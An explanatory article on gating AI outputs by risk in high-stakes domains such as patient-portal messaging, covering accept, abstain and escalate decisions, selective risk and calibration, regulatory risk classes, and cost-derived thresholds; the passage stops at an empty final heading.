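# Accept, abstain or escalate: gating AI outputs by risk in high-stakes domains

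## What an output gate does

An output gate is the step between an AI system's output and its use. It releases some outputs, withholds others, and sends the rest to a person or a stronger system. Engineers add gates because every AI system makes some mistakes, and in fields such as medicine a single mistake can do far more harm than a delay. The practice is older than modern AI. Machines designed in the 1950s to read printed numerals on bank cheques could already reject a character they could not identify.

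A gate's decision depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. The likelihood is hard to estimate because an AI system's own confidence is often misleading. Some gates therefore also check for contradictions, meaning pairs of statements about the same case that cannot both be true, and send any case with a contradiction to a person, however high the system's confidence. This rule catches errors that a confidence score misses, but it gives reviewers more work.

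### One message through the gate

Suppose a hospital uses a large language model to draft replies to the messages that patients send through its website. Some patients ask where to park, while others report a new symptom after a change of dose. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, found 35 studies of such drafting tools from 2023 to 2025, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. In the live pilots, nearly all drafts needed a clinician's edits before sending. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, recommends that a clinician check every draft. The hospital in this example, however, lets its gate release some drafts without a clinician reading them.

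One reason to gate AI outputs, rather than have people check them all, is that checking takes a good deal of time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that software in a New York health system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no reply, and that the 75 professionals in the study used only 19.4% of the drafts. Reviewers also miss errors. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 messages with AI drafts, four of which were flawed. Between 13 and 15 participants did not adequately address the errors, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians.

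A patient writes that her blood pressure tablets went up to 10 mg on Monday and that she has felt dizzy when standing up since then. She asks whether to keep taking them. The model drafts a friendly reply saying that dizziness often passes within days and that she should continue with her usual 5 mg.

The gate first assigns the draft to a risk class, a group of outputs that share one set of rules and for which an error would do a similar degree of harm. Advice about medicines belongs to the strictest class, where the hospital releases nothing with a trust estimate below 0.95. (The cutoffs here are invented.) A trust estimate is a number meant to measure how likely an output is to be correct. There are several ways to produce one, and the hospital's method gives this draft 0.97, which is above the cutoff.

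A contradiction check then compares the draft with the patient's message and her record. The message gives her current dose as 10 mg, but the draft and the medication list in her record give it as 5 mg. The list may be out of date, or the patient may have misread the box, and the check cannot establish which. The hospital has an override rule for this situation, which fixes the gate's decision when one condition holds, whatever the overall trust estimate. The case goes to a nurse with the draft and both doses, and the nurse has to answer within the hour.

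A patient's question about parking arrives at the same time. Its draft scores 0.93, lower than the draft the gate held back. But the cutoff for practical information is 0.80 and the check finds no conflict, so the gate sends the reply immediately, without human review.

Working systems vary their cutoffs in a similar way. *Improving LLM Reliability through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (Sharma, Tapas and Patra, 2026) describes a gate whose safety detector has a threshold that starts at 0.80, rises to 0.95 for medical use and falls to 0.70 for creative writing. The gate can allow, constrain or refuse an output, but it cannot escalate it to a person.

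### Accept, abstain or escalate

The hospital's gate has three basic actions. It can accept an output, which releases it for use without further review. It can abstain, which withholds the output without passing the case to anyone, so the user gets no answer or learns that none is available. It can also escalate, which hands the case to a person or a stronger system that must deal with it.

The draft stays unsent whether the gate abstains or escalates. If the gate abstains, the dizzy patient has to decide alone whether to take tomorrow's tablet, whereas escalating gives a particular nurse a duty to act, and the hospital can find out whether the nurse did. A notice advising the patient to contact her clinic is still an abstention, because she still has to find help herself.

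The difference between abstaining and escalating also affects how costs are counted. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) compares the costs of acting and escalating: escalation costs a person's labour, a wrong action costs more than that, and a correct action costs nothing. The model does not include abstention. If a hospital added it at zero cost because it takes no staff time, abstention would appear to be the cheapest response to every doubtful message, although patients would bear the cost.

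Abstention still has its place. If a patient asks the assistant which shares to buy, a short refusal harms nobody and spares the nurse.

### Asking as a fourth action

Many systems add a fourth action, asking the user a clarifying question. For example, a patient who asks where to park may mean either of the hospital's two sites. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) instructs the model under test to answer when it has only one reliable answer, even if the question can be read in several ways, and to abstain when it has no reliable answer under any reading. That leaves clarification for questions whose readings lead to different answers, so the assistant doesn't need to ask the patient which site they mean if both share a car park.

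Definitions of abstention vary. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as write), counts asking the user for clarification as a kind of abstention. When a user's instructions contradict each other, an agent passes if it points out the contradiction and asks what the user wants, and fails if it drops one of the instructions without saying so.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, argue that a choice between only answering and abstaining lumps together cases that lack a fact someone could supply and cases that need a clinician, though the two call for different responses. They tested three models on 50 synthetic patient cases, each shown with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its evidence, for a total of 200 situations. In each situation, the models chose between giving a diagnosis, asking for one more item and deferring to a clinician,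 without knowing how much evidence remained. The models disagreed in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the evidence revealed, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT 5.6 Terra. Some of that gap may come from the settings, because GPT ran with reasoning switched off.

The extra options did not make Qwen a better decision-maker overall. Compared with a version that could only diagnose or abstain, the version with more options avoided 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses but gave up 43 of 105 correct ones, and the total rate of wrong diagnoses barely changed. Asking a question seems to have made the model more willing to diagnose without making it more accurate. It went on to diagnose in 68% of cases after a question it chose itself, against 57% after a randomly chosen item, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Its diagnoses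 were right 65% of the time after its own question and 67% after the random item. The cases have no agreed label for the best action, so the experiment cannot show which model chose well. The results do suggest that a gate should rerun its checks after the user replies, rather than assume that the reply makes it safe to answer.

A hospital also cannot count on the drafting model to ask questions unprompted. *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports on a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 portal messages, in which AI drafts often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) adds that the drafts often missed clinical context. Asking the dizzy patient which strength is printed on the box could resolve the contradiction in a minute. But she might not read her messages until the evening, and her dizziness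 needs attention whichever strength it is, so the sensible course is to ask her and alert the nurse at the same time.

### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Two measures describe how a gate performs. Coverage is the share of cases in which the gate accepts the output, and selective risk is the error rate among accepted outputs. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gives formulas for both. Let g be 1 when the gate accepts a case and 0 when it does not, and let ℓ be the loss the output causes, from 0 for a correct output up to 1. Coverage is then Φ = E[g], and selective risk is the average loss over the accepted cases, R = E[ℓ·g] / Φ.

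The table ranks ten of the hospital's drafts by trust estimate. For each row, the last two columns give the result of a single cutoff that accepts that draft and every draft above it.

| Subject of the message | Trust estimate | Draft correct? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting hours | 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| Dizziness after a dose change | 0.97 | no | 20% | 50% |
| Where to see test results | 0.95 | yes | 30% | 33% |
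| Parking | 0.93 | yes | 40% | 25% |
| Moving an appointment | 0.90 | yes | 50% | 20% |
| Fasting before a blood test | 0.88 | yes | 60% | 17% |
| Repeat prescription | 0.84 | yes | 70% | 14% |
| Changing a dressing | 0.75 | yes | 80% | 12.5% |
| Rash after a new antibiotic | 0.62 | no | 90% | 22% |
| Taking two medicines together | 0.55 | no | 100% | 30% |

A gate reduces errors among the accepted drafts by accepting fewer of them. If it accepts all ten drafts, it has full coverage and a selective risk of 30%. Refusing the lowest-scoring draft lowers the risk to 22%, and refusing the next lowest as well lowers it to 12.5%.

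Raising the cutoff past that point removes six correct drafts before it removes the dizziness draft, which is wrong but scores 0.97. Until then, the error makes up a growing share of the accepted drafts. A cutoff above 0.97 removes it, but the gate then accepts only one draft in ten. Combining the contradiction check with a cutoff of 0.75 also removes the error and leaves seven accepted drafts, all correct.

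The table assigns a loss of 1 to every error, so wrong directions to the car park count the same as a wrong dose. A hospital can assign a smaller loss to less serious errors, or keep a separate table for each risk class.

Estimates are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the outputs rated 90% likely to be correct are correct. The ten estimates average 0.84 and seven of the drafts are correct, which hints at overconfidence, though ten drafts are far too few to establish it. Calibration is separate from good ranking. If the hospital subtracted 0.14 from every estimate, the order of the drafts and the last two columns would stay the same, but the meaning of a cutoff would change. A manager who accepts only drafts above 0.95 expects at most about one error in twenty, which is justified only if the estimates are calibrated.

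Language models often misjudge their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often each model escalated, then compared these with the models' actual accuracy on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's overall estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some moderation decisions. A hospital that checked calibration only across all its messages could miss the same pattern if underestimates on parking questions offset overestimates on questions about medicines. Newer models have since replaced the eight in the study, so the figures may not hold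 for current systems, but each kind of case still needs to be checked separately.

### From the reject option to language models

In 1957, C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out statistically when machines that read magnetic-ink numerals should reject a character instead of reading it. His 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejects, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), gives the general rule, which is to reject a character when the probability of its most likely reading falls below a threshold. For any given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer characters. Chow also noted that the rule rejects some characters that would have been read correctly. The first rejections remove the most errors, and each further reduction in errors requires more rejections.

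One of his results shows why calibration is useful. If the machine's probabilities are right, its operator can calculate the error rate from the rejections alone, without having to identify any errors. For the top eight drafts in the hospital's table, the estimates imply a selective risk of about 10%, compared with a true figure of 12.5%.

In Chow's work, rejected characters went to "rescan or manual inspection". A rescan resembles asking for more information, and manual inspection is escalation, so the original reject option assumed that someone would deal with the rejected characters.

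El-Yaniv and Wiener named the field selective classification and put the trade-off between risk and coverage at its centre. They studied an idealised setting in which one of the candidate rules for sorting cases is perfectly accurate. To avoid all errors, their method accepts a case only when every candidate rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. They proved that no other error-free method accepts more cases. The method uses no confidence score, and a single disagreement blocks a case, so it resembles the later rule that a contradiction should override a high score. However, for one common family of rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed data on which any error-free method has to refuse every case.

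Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the approach to deep neural networks in 2017. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), they used the network's highest output probability as its confidence score and chose the cutoff so that the error rate would stay below a target with high probability. For language, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites a 2020 paper on selective question answering by Kamath, Jia and Liang, and several methods for large language models from 2024 to 2026. The definitions have hardly changed over this period. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a system answers when its uncertainty score is at or below a cutoff and abstains otherwise, and the formula does not include Chow's human inspector.

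Other recent gates do pass questions on to a recipient. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) train a model to choose, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning (training by reward) raised the quality of Qwen3-4B's choices from 0.51 to 0.80, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and left its problem-solving intact. Training the same model to imitate the correct choices lowered the quality of its choices to 0.41 and cut its problem-solving to 13% of the original level.

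## Sorting outputs by the harm an error would do

The hospital's gate must put each draft in a risk class before applying a cutoff, such as 0.80 for practical information or 0.95 for advice about medicines. The class should depend on how much harm an error would do, not on how likely an error is. If the hospital moved advice about medicines to a lower class because the model rarely gets it wrong, it would count the model's reliability twice, once in the class and once in the score.

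The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, suggests a way to separate the two. Its *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) notes that experts have no agreed method for estimating how often software will fail. It therefore proposes setting the probability of failure at 1 and working out what harm would follow. The hospital would assume that the draft is wrong and ask what would happen to the patient.

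### What puts an output in a class

The most obvious factor is how severe the harm would be. IMDRF gives an example scale from negligible to catastrophic, and counts indirect harms such as a delayed diagnosis or an unnecessary invasive test. A reply that persuades a patient to wait can therefore do severe harm even if it recommends nothing dangerous.

Whether a harm can be reversed is a separate consideration. A patient who loses an appointment can usually get another, but one who breaks a hip in a fall may never walk as well again.

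Harm also depends on whether someone notices the error in time. A patient given wrong directions to the car park finds out on arrival, but one given the wrong dose may feel nothing until the damage is done. Readers' expertise helps only if they have time to use it, and IMDRF asks whether users have enough time to review the basis for an output.

Finally, some outputs inform a person and others take effect directly. IMDRF describes four degrees of autonomy. Non-autonomous software helps a user decide, supervised software acts while a user watches and can stop it, and autonomous software acts with no user involved. Conditionally autonomous software acts alone only in some cases, such as clearing normal findings but sending abnormal ones to a clinician. The hospital's gate makes its drafting tool conditionally autonomous in a similar way.

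The table applies these considerations to four of the hospital's messages. It adds a middle class between practical information and the strictest class.

| Subject of the message | Harm if the draft is wrong | Reversible? | Noticed in time? | Informs or acts? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | The patient arrives late | Yes | Yes, on arrival | Informs | Practical |
| Moving an appointment | The patient loses a slot and waits for another | Usually | Perhaps not before the day | Acts, by changing the booking | Middle |
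| Fasting before a blood test | A misleading result, and perhaps unneeded treatment | Usually, by repeating the test | Perhaps not, since the laboratory cannot tell that she ate | Informs | Middle |
| Dizziness after a dose change | A fall, or poorly controlled blood pressure | Not always | Unlikely | Informs, but the patient may act on it alone | Strictest |

The appointment message is in the middle class because the assistant changes the booking itself. If it only gave the patient a number to call, the message would belong in the practical class, because the clerk who answered could catch a mistake. An error in the fasting message could stay hidden and distort a later decision, even though the message looks like practical information. The dizzy patient is asking because she cannot judge the answer herself, so she is unlikely to catch a mistake in it.

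Scoring these columns as points and adding them up would be a mistake. Three reassuring answers could then offset an alarming one, and an irreversible injury would look acceptable because the output only informs a decision. IMDRF likewise warns that the factors depend on each other and carry unequal weight. A safer rule starts from the severity of the harm, lets the other answers raise the class, and lowers it only for a specific protection, such as the clerk on the telephone. The hospital can then assign penalties to each class and derive its cutoffs from them.

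### Medical software categories

Regulators have sorted medical software by the harm it could do for more than a decade. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) defines four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), based on how serious the patient's condition is and how significant the software's information is to the decision.

| What the software's information does | Patient's condition is not serious | Condition is serious | Condition is critical |
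|---|---|---|---|
| Informs management | I | I | II |
| Drives management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

Software that treats or diagnoses leads to immediate or near-term action. Software that drives clinical management guides the next test or treatment, and software that informs clinical management triggers no near-term action. A program that reads brain scans to choose treatment for an acute stroke is in category IV, while one that stores blood pressure readings for later review is in category I.

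The definitions of the conditions take into account reversibility and the chance of noticing an error. In a critical condition, the user may have too little time to reflect on the output, whereas a serious condition normally leaves time to spot a bad recommendation. IMDRF also treats a serious condition as critical if lay people use the software without professional support.

The rule for lay users can change a category. IMDRF places a calculator that works out mealtime insulin doses for diabetic patients in category II because it considers the condition not normally time-critical. If patients used the calculator without professional support, the rule would move it to category III.

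The dizziness draft raises the same problem. It guides the use of a medicine, so it drives management, and the condition is at least serious. The draft would fit category II if a nurse read it first, but category III if it went straight to the patient, who would then be an unsupported lay user. It would be circular for the hospital to choose category II because a nurse reviews such drafts, and then use the lower category to justify skipping the review. The forum's 2025 document avoids this by putting categorisation before any risk controls. The hospital should therefore classify each draft as if nobody will check it.

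### The EU AI Act's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies two main groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems with listed uses, which include sorting emergency patients, assessing creditworthiness and screening job applicants. The second is AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

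Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article does not generally require a person to approve each output. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

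The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

### Why a gate needs a class for each output

Both schemes classify systems or the uses their manufacturers intend. If software is intended for several conditions, IMDRF gives it the highest category that any of them requires. This suits a regulator, who has to decide before the software goes on sale how much evidence to demand, but it is too coarse for a gate, which handles one output at a time.

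If the hospital's drafting tool counted as a high-risk medical device, its replies about parking would have the same legal class as its advice about medicines. A gate that copied the legal class would apply the strictest cutoff to every parking reply, and nurses would spend time on messages that could hardly hurt anyone. It would be worse to check a risky reply too loosely. A tool for general enquiries might fall outside the high-risk category, but the dizzy patient could still write to it, so a low legal class doesn't show that any particular reply is safe.

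Two answers to the same question can belong in different classes. Wrongly telling a patient with a new rash to wait a week could do her much more harm than wrongly telling her to see a doctor today, which would mean an unnecessary trip. Some public bodies apply the same idea by letting a machine approve applications but not refuse them. The legal class still matters because it sets the hospital's duties for the whole system, but the gate must sort outputs more finely within that class.

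### A numerical case from payments

EU payment law sorts individual transactions by possible loss. Banks and other payment providers must normally ask people paying online for at least two proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. This is called strong customer authentication. A provider may skip it for a payment it judges low-risk, under an exemption for transaction risk analysis.

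The exemption has three main conditions. The payment must not exceed a set amount, the provider's fraud rate must be low enough for that amount, and a real-time check must find no warning sign, such as abnormal spending. The limits come from the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2017). The last column multiplies each card fraud-rate limit by the largest payment in its band.

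| Payment up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers | Card rate × largest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | €0.05 |

A card provider that wants to exempt payments of €500 has to show a fraud rate 13 times lower than one that stops at €100. If payments were fraudulent as often as the limit allows, the expected loss on the largest card payment would be 13 cents in the lowest band, 15 cents in the middle one and 5 cents in the top one. The rule therefore keeps the expected loss roughly level across the first two bands, then lowers it in the top band, where the fraud limit tightens faster than the payment amount grows.

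Providers disagreed on whether to calculate a separate fraud rate for each band. The European Banking Authority (EBA) settled the question in *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*. A provider calculates one rate for all its remote card payments, whatever their size, and compares it with each band's limit. A provider with a rate of 0.10% can exempt card payments only up to €100.

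The regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, defines the rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. The calculation includes payments that went through strong authentication as well as those that skipped it, so the rate is not the gate's selective risk.

The overall fraud rate can be much lower than the rate among exempted payments. Suppose a provider exempts a tenth of its card payments by value and loses 0.5% of that tenth to fraud, but only 0.02% of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.068%, which is within the €100 limit, although fraud among the exempted payments is nearly four times the limit. Providers must also record fraud separately for each exemption, so a supervisor can find the problem, but the limit applies only to the overall rate. A hospital that copied the scheme should set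 its limit on the errors among accepted drafts in each class.

The rule for suspending the exemption is easier to copy. According to the regulation on EUR-Lex, a provider must report to its supervisor as soon as its rate exceeds the limit for a band. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it must stop using the exemption in that band until its rate has been at or below the limit for a quarter. Meanwhile, it can keep using the exemption in lower bands. A hospital could likewise stop automatically sending advice about medicines while still automatically answering questions about parking.

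These figures still apply, although the EU is replacing the law behind them. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, but that the regulation was not yet law on 2 November. The agreed text, published by the Council of the EU, keeps an exemption based on transaction risk analysis but contains no new percentages in the articles on authentication. It leaves the conditions and the method of calculating fraud rates to new technical standards, which the EBA must draft within a year of the regulation's entry into force. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force (Mondaq, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*).

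Payments are unusually easy to sort because the amount is known in advance and is the most that can be lost immediately. Medical advice has no such number, so someone has to judge how much harm an error would do.

### How NOHARM grades medical advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that grades the harm of individual recommendations. They took 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice, ten from each of ten specialties. Eight language models proposed actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, which the researchers condensed to 4,249 options. Three doctors then rated each option on a nine-point scale that combines whether the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm with how severe the harm would be.

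The scale covers omissions as well as harmful actions, grading each appropriate option by the harm of leaving it out. In the paper's simplified example of an uncomplicated urinary infection, a model should recommend a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to return. Sending the patient to the emergency department counts as inappropriate, so referring a patient to a higher level of care is not automatically the safe choice.

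Wu and colleagues report frequency and severity separately, and also combine them in a safety score. Each error has a weight w that grows with severity. The harm in a case is H = min(w_severe, sum of the weights), and the case's safety is 1 − H / w_severe. Several moderate errors can therefore count as much as one severe error, but the harm in a case can't exceed the weight of one severe error. Average safety ranged from 46.1% to 69.5% across the 31 models tested. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than ten general physicians who answered a subset of the cases without AI.

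The worst model made at least one severe error in 22% of cases, and the best in about 9%. Omissions made up 50.2% of all harmful errors but 76.6% of the severe ones. Most of the models date from 2025 and have since been replaced, so the rates may not hold for current systems. Most cases were also low-urgency, and there were only ten per specialty. Still, omissions were the main type of severe error in nearly every model, which is a reason to check newer models for them.

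The researchers tested how much harm omissions can do by scoring an imaginary model that only reassures the patient and recommends nothing. It made 29 severe errors, fewer than the roughly 40 made by the worst real models, but it could have caused severe harm in about 29% of cases, more than any real model. The worst real models' errors fell in fewer cases, with about two in each affected case. For a gate, the share of cases affected is more useful than the number of errors, because a nurse who receives a case can deal with every error in it.

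Greater caution did not reliably make the models safer. Wu and colleagues measured restraint as the share of a model's appropriate and uncertain recommendations that were appropriate, and found that safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint. A change of prompt made GPT-5, a highly restrained model, less restrained and safer. The same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had little restraint to begin with, less safe. A hospital should therefore not put a draft in a low-harm class because it recommends little, since a reply such as "This usually passes" may be the most dangerous one a patient could receive.

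### When the classifier gets the class wrong

NOHARM's doctors graded their options in advance, but a gate has to classify a new draft within seconds, usually with another model or a set of rules. Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 messages a day, of which 100 belong in the strictest class and 900 in the practical class, leaving the middle class aside. The classifier correctly recognises 95 of the 100 and puts the other five in the practical class. (These figures are invented too.)

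The gate will now accept any of those five drafts that scores 0.80 or more. Raising the strictest cutoff, say from 0.95 to 0.99, cannot remove the risk from misclassified drafts, because the gate never applies that cutoff to them. Classification errors are also hard to discover, since no clinician reads an accepted draft unless the hospital samples it. A check that runs in every class gives some protection. If the dizziness draft were put in the practical class, the check would still detect the contradiction between the two doses and send the draft to a nurse.

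The usual remedy is to choose the higher class when in doubt. A message that asks about parking and mentions chest pain belongs in the strictest class, much as the IMDRF gives software with several uses the highest category that applies. The same goes for a message that the classifier rates as 90% likely to be practical and 10% likely to be about symptoms.

Moving doubtful messages up also subjects harmless ones to stricter checks. Suppose it corrects four of the five misplaced messages but also moves 90 practical ones into the strictest class. The hospital then applies the stricter cutoff to more than 22 harmless messages for each dangerous one it recovers. Not all of the promoted drafts need review, because the gate still accepts those that score at least 0.95. But if the hospital promoted every message that raised even slight doubt, nearly all messages would end up in one class, and the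 sorting would achieve nothing.

NOHARM instead resolves doubt in favor of the lower grade. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe, and otherwise moved it down a grade. This suits a benchmark because it prevents one pessimistic rater from inflating the count of severe errors. A gate that uses these grades should reverse the rule, since a single doctor's concern about severe harm is a good reason for a person to review the output.

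Taking the higher class fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. Fixed rules can help by setting a minimum class for outputs that contain certain wording, whatever class the classifier assigns. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, lists suitable signals: instructions to start or stop a treatment, warnings against a medicine, doses, statements about urgency, high-risk drugs and unsupported certainty. Doshi gives more weight to discouraging a patient from seeking care than to ordinary mentions of urgency. The list was designed for comparing models rather than for use in a live system, and Doshi tested it on small, older models.

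The results show the danger of relying on one signal. Across 200 test questions, none of the three main models gave an explicit dose, so a rule that looked only for doses would have flagged nothing, even though the largest of them gave a treatment instruction in 31% of its replies. Doshi also warns that phrase matching can miss subtler unsafe advice and flag harmless text.

Searching a draft for listed phrases cannot detect advice that the draft leaves out. Suppose a patient reports a rash and swollen lips after taking a new antibiotic, and the draft recommends only a soothing cream. The patient's message describes a possible allergic reaction that needs urgent care, but the draft on its own looks harmless. The gate should therefore classify the message and the draft separately and apply the higher of the two harm classes.

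## Turning costs into decision thresholds

Once a draft has a risk class, the gate needs cutoffs for that class. The hospital's cutoffs of 0.80 for practical information and 0.95 for advice about medicines were arbitrary. The hospital can calculate better ones if it can say how much harm a released error does, what a review costs, how many errors reviewers miss, and how much harm it does to leave a patient without an answer.

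### The cost of each action

Let p be the probability that a draft is wrong, which is 1 minus the trust estimate if the estimates are calibrated. Four other quantities are the same for every draft in a class:

- L is the loss if a wrong draft reaches the patient.
- h is the cost of a review, whether or not the reviewer finds anything.
- m is the share of errors that the reviewer misses.
- a is the cost of abstaining, most of which falls on the patient.

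Accepting a draft costs nothing if it is right and L if it is wrong, so the expected cost is pL, where p is the probability that the draft is wrong. Escalating costs h for the review, plus L if the draft is wrong and the reviewer misses the error. If the reviewer misses a wrong draft with probability m, the expected cost of escalating is h + mpL. Abstaining costs a. The gate chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

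This model assumes that a reviewer who spots an error can correct it at no extra cost, and that reviewers miss the same share of errors in doubtful drafts as in good ones. The costs can be in dollars or minutes of staff time, as long as they share a unit, because only their ratios affect the decision.

Accepting is cheaper than escalating when pL < h + mpL. Collecting the terms in p gives

p < h / ((1 − m)L).

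The denominator is the harm that a review prevents, on average, when the draft is wrong. Escalating is cheaper than abstaining when h + mpL < a, which gives

p < (a − h) / (mL).

Suppose that for advice about medicines L = 1000, h = 10, m = 0.3 and a = 100. The first threshold is 10 / 700, or about 1.4%, and the second is 90 / 300, or 30%. The gate accepts drafts with a risk of error below 1.4%, escalates those between 1.4% and 30%, and abstains above 30%.

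| Probability that the draft is wrong | Accept | Escalate | Abstain | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 11.5 | 100 | Accept |
| 3% | 30 | 19 | 100 | Escalate |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 100 | Escalate |
| 30% | 300 | 100 | 100 | Escalate or abstain |
| 50% | 500 | 160 | 100 | Abstain |

The draft for the dizzy patient had a trust estimate of 0.97, so p is 3%. At these costs, the gate would have sent it to a nurse even without the contradiction check, because the right cutoff is about 0.986 rather than 0.95. A draft with the same wrong dose and a trust estimate of 0.99 would still pass the cutoff.

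For practical information, suppose that L = 20 and a = 2, while h and m stay the same. Accepting has a lower expected cost than abstaining when p < a / L, which is 10%, so the gate accepts below 10% and abstains above it. It never escalates, because a review costs 10 even if it catches every error, while showing the patient a notice with the switchboard's number costs 2.

Escalation compares best with the alternatives at p = a / L, where accepting and abstaining both cost a. Escalating there costs h + ma, so a class has a use for reviewers only if h < (1 − m)a. With h = 10, the medicines class meets this condition because (1 − m)a is 70, but the practical class doesn't because (1 − m)a is 1.4. L drops out of the condition, so a large loss doesn't justify a review queue unless abstaining also costs the hospital enough.

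### Choosing the numbers

The acceptance threshold is inversely proportional to L. If the hospital can only say that a wrong dose costs between 500 and 2000, the threshold lies anywhere from 2.9% down to 0.7%. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) shows one way to build up the cost of an error. It sets the cost of triage by a person at 1 and the cost of sending a support ticket to the wrong team at 5, because a misrouted ticket still needs triage later, after a delay and some rework. These numbers are illustrative, so the paper's conclusions about deployment all depend on the assumed ratio.

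A worse reviewer raises the acceptance threshold. If the miss rate m is 0.7 instead of 0.3, the gate accepts medicines drafts up to 3.3% and abstains above 12.9%. It releases more drafts unchecked because a review that catches few errors is a poor use of 10 units. Above m = 0.9, the gate never escalates drafts in this class. A hospital that assumes m = 0 because a clinician "signs off" the draft will send too many cases to review and trust the results too much.

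The thresholds also depend on p being accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimates always raises expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. Strict classes leave little room for such bias. If the hospital's trust estimates are two percentage points too high, the gate accepts drafts with a true error probability of up to 3.4%. At that probability, accepting costs about 34 and escalating costs about 20.

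Separate thresholds can compensate for some of these errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single threshold is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes one for each class of data. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares two remedies on a system that would have an average loss of 0.306 per item if it accepted every answer, where a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1. Correcting the confidence scores and using one threshold reduced the loss by up to 0.028 per item compared with using one threshold on the original scores. Keeping the original scores and setting a threshold for each group of cases reduced it by as much.

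### Chow's rule and its relatives

With only two actions, the model reduces to the rule that Chow worked out for character readers. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule as rejecting a case when its expected loss exceeds the cost of rejecting it. If the hospital could abstain but not escalate, it would accept medicines drafts with an error probability of up to a / L, or 10%. Adding reviewers lowers the limit to 1.4%, because escalating a draft between those values has a lower expected cost than releasing it or abstaining.

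If the hospital could escalate but not abstain, and its reviewers caught every error, the threshold would be h / L. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the same rule in terms of the probability of being right. In their model, a system should act when that probability is at least 1 minus the ratio of review cost to error cost, so if an error costs four times as much as a review, the cutoff is 75%.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to find the cost ratio that would justify a given threshold. According to *Answer or Abstain* (2026), a confidence threshold of t is optimal when an error costs 1 / (1 − t) times as much as an abstention, with both costs measured relative to a correct answer. A threshold of 0.75 implies a ratio of 4, and a threshold of 0.9 implies a ratio of 10. A manager who picks 0.95 because it sounds safe is treating a wrong answer as 20 times as bad as no answer, perhaps without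 realizing it.

Chow's rule only requires knowing whether the classifier's probability of being right is above a cutoff, so the accuracy of a gate's probability estimates matters most near that cutoff. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2 and an error cost of 1. The classifier should then answer if its probability of being right exceeds 0.8, whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96.

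### Why the order is accept, escalate, abstain

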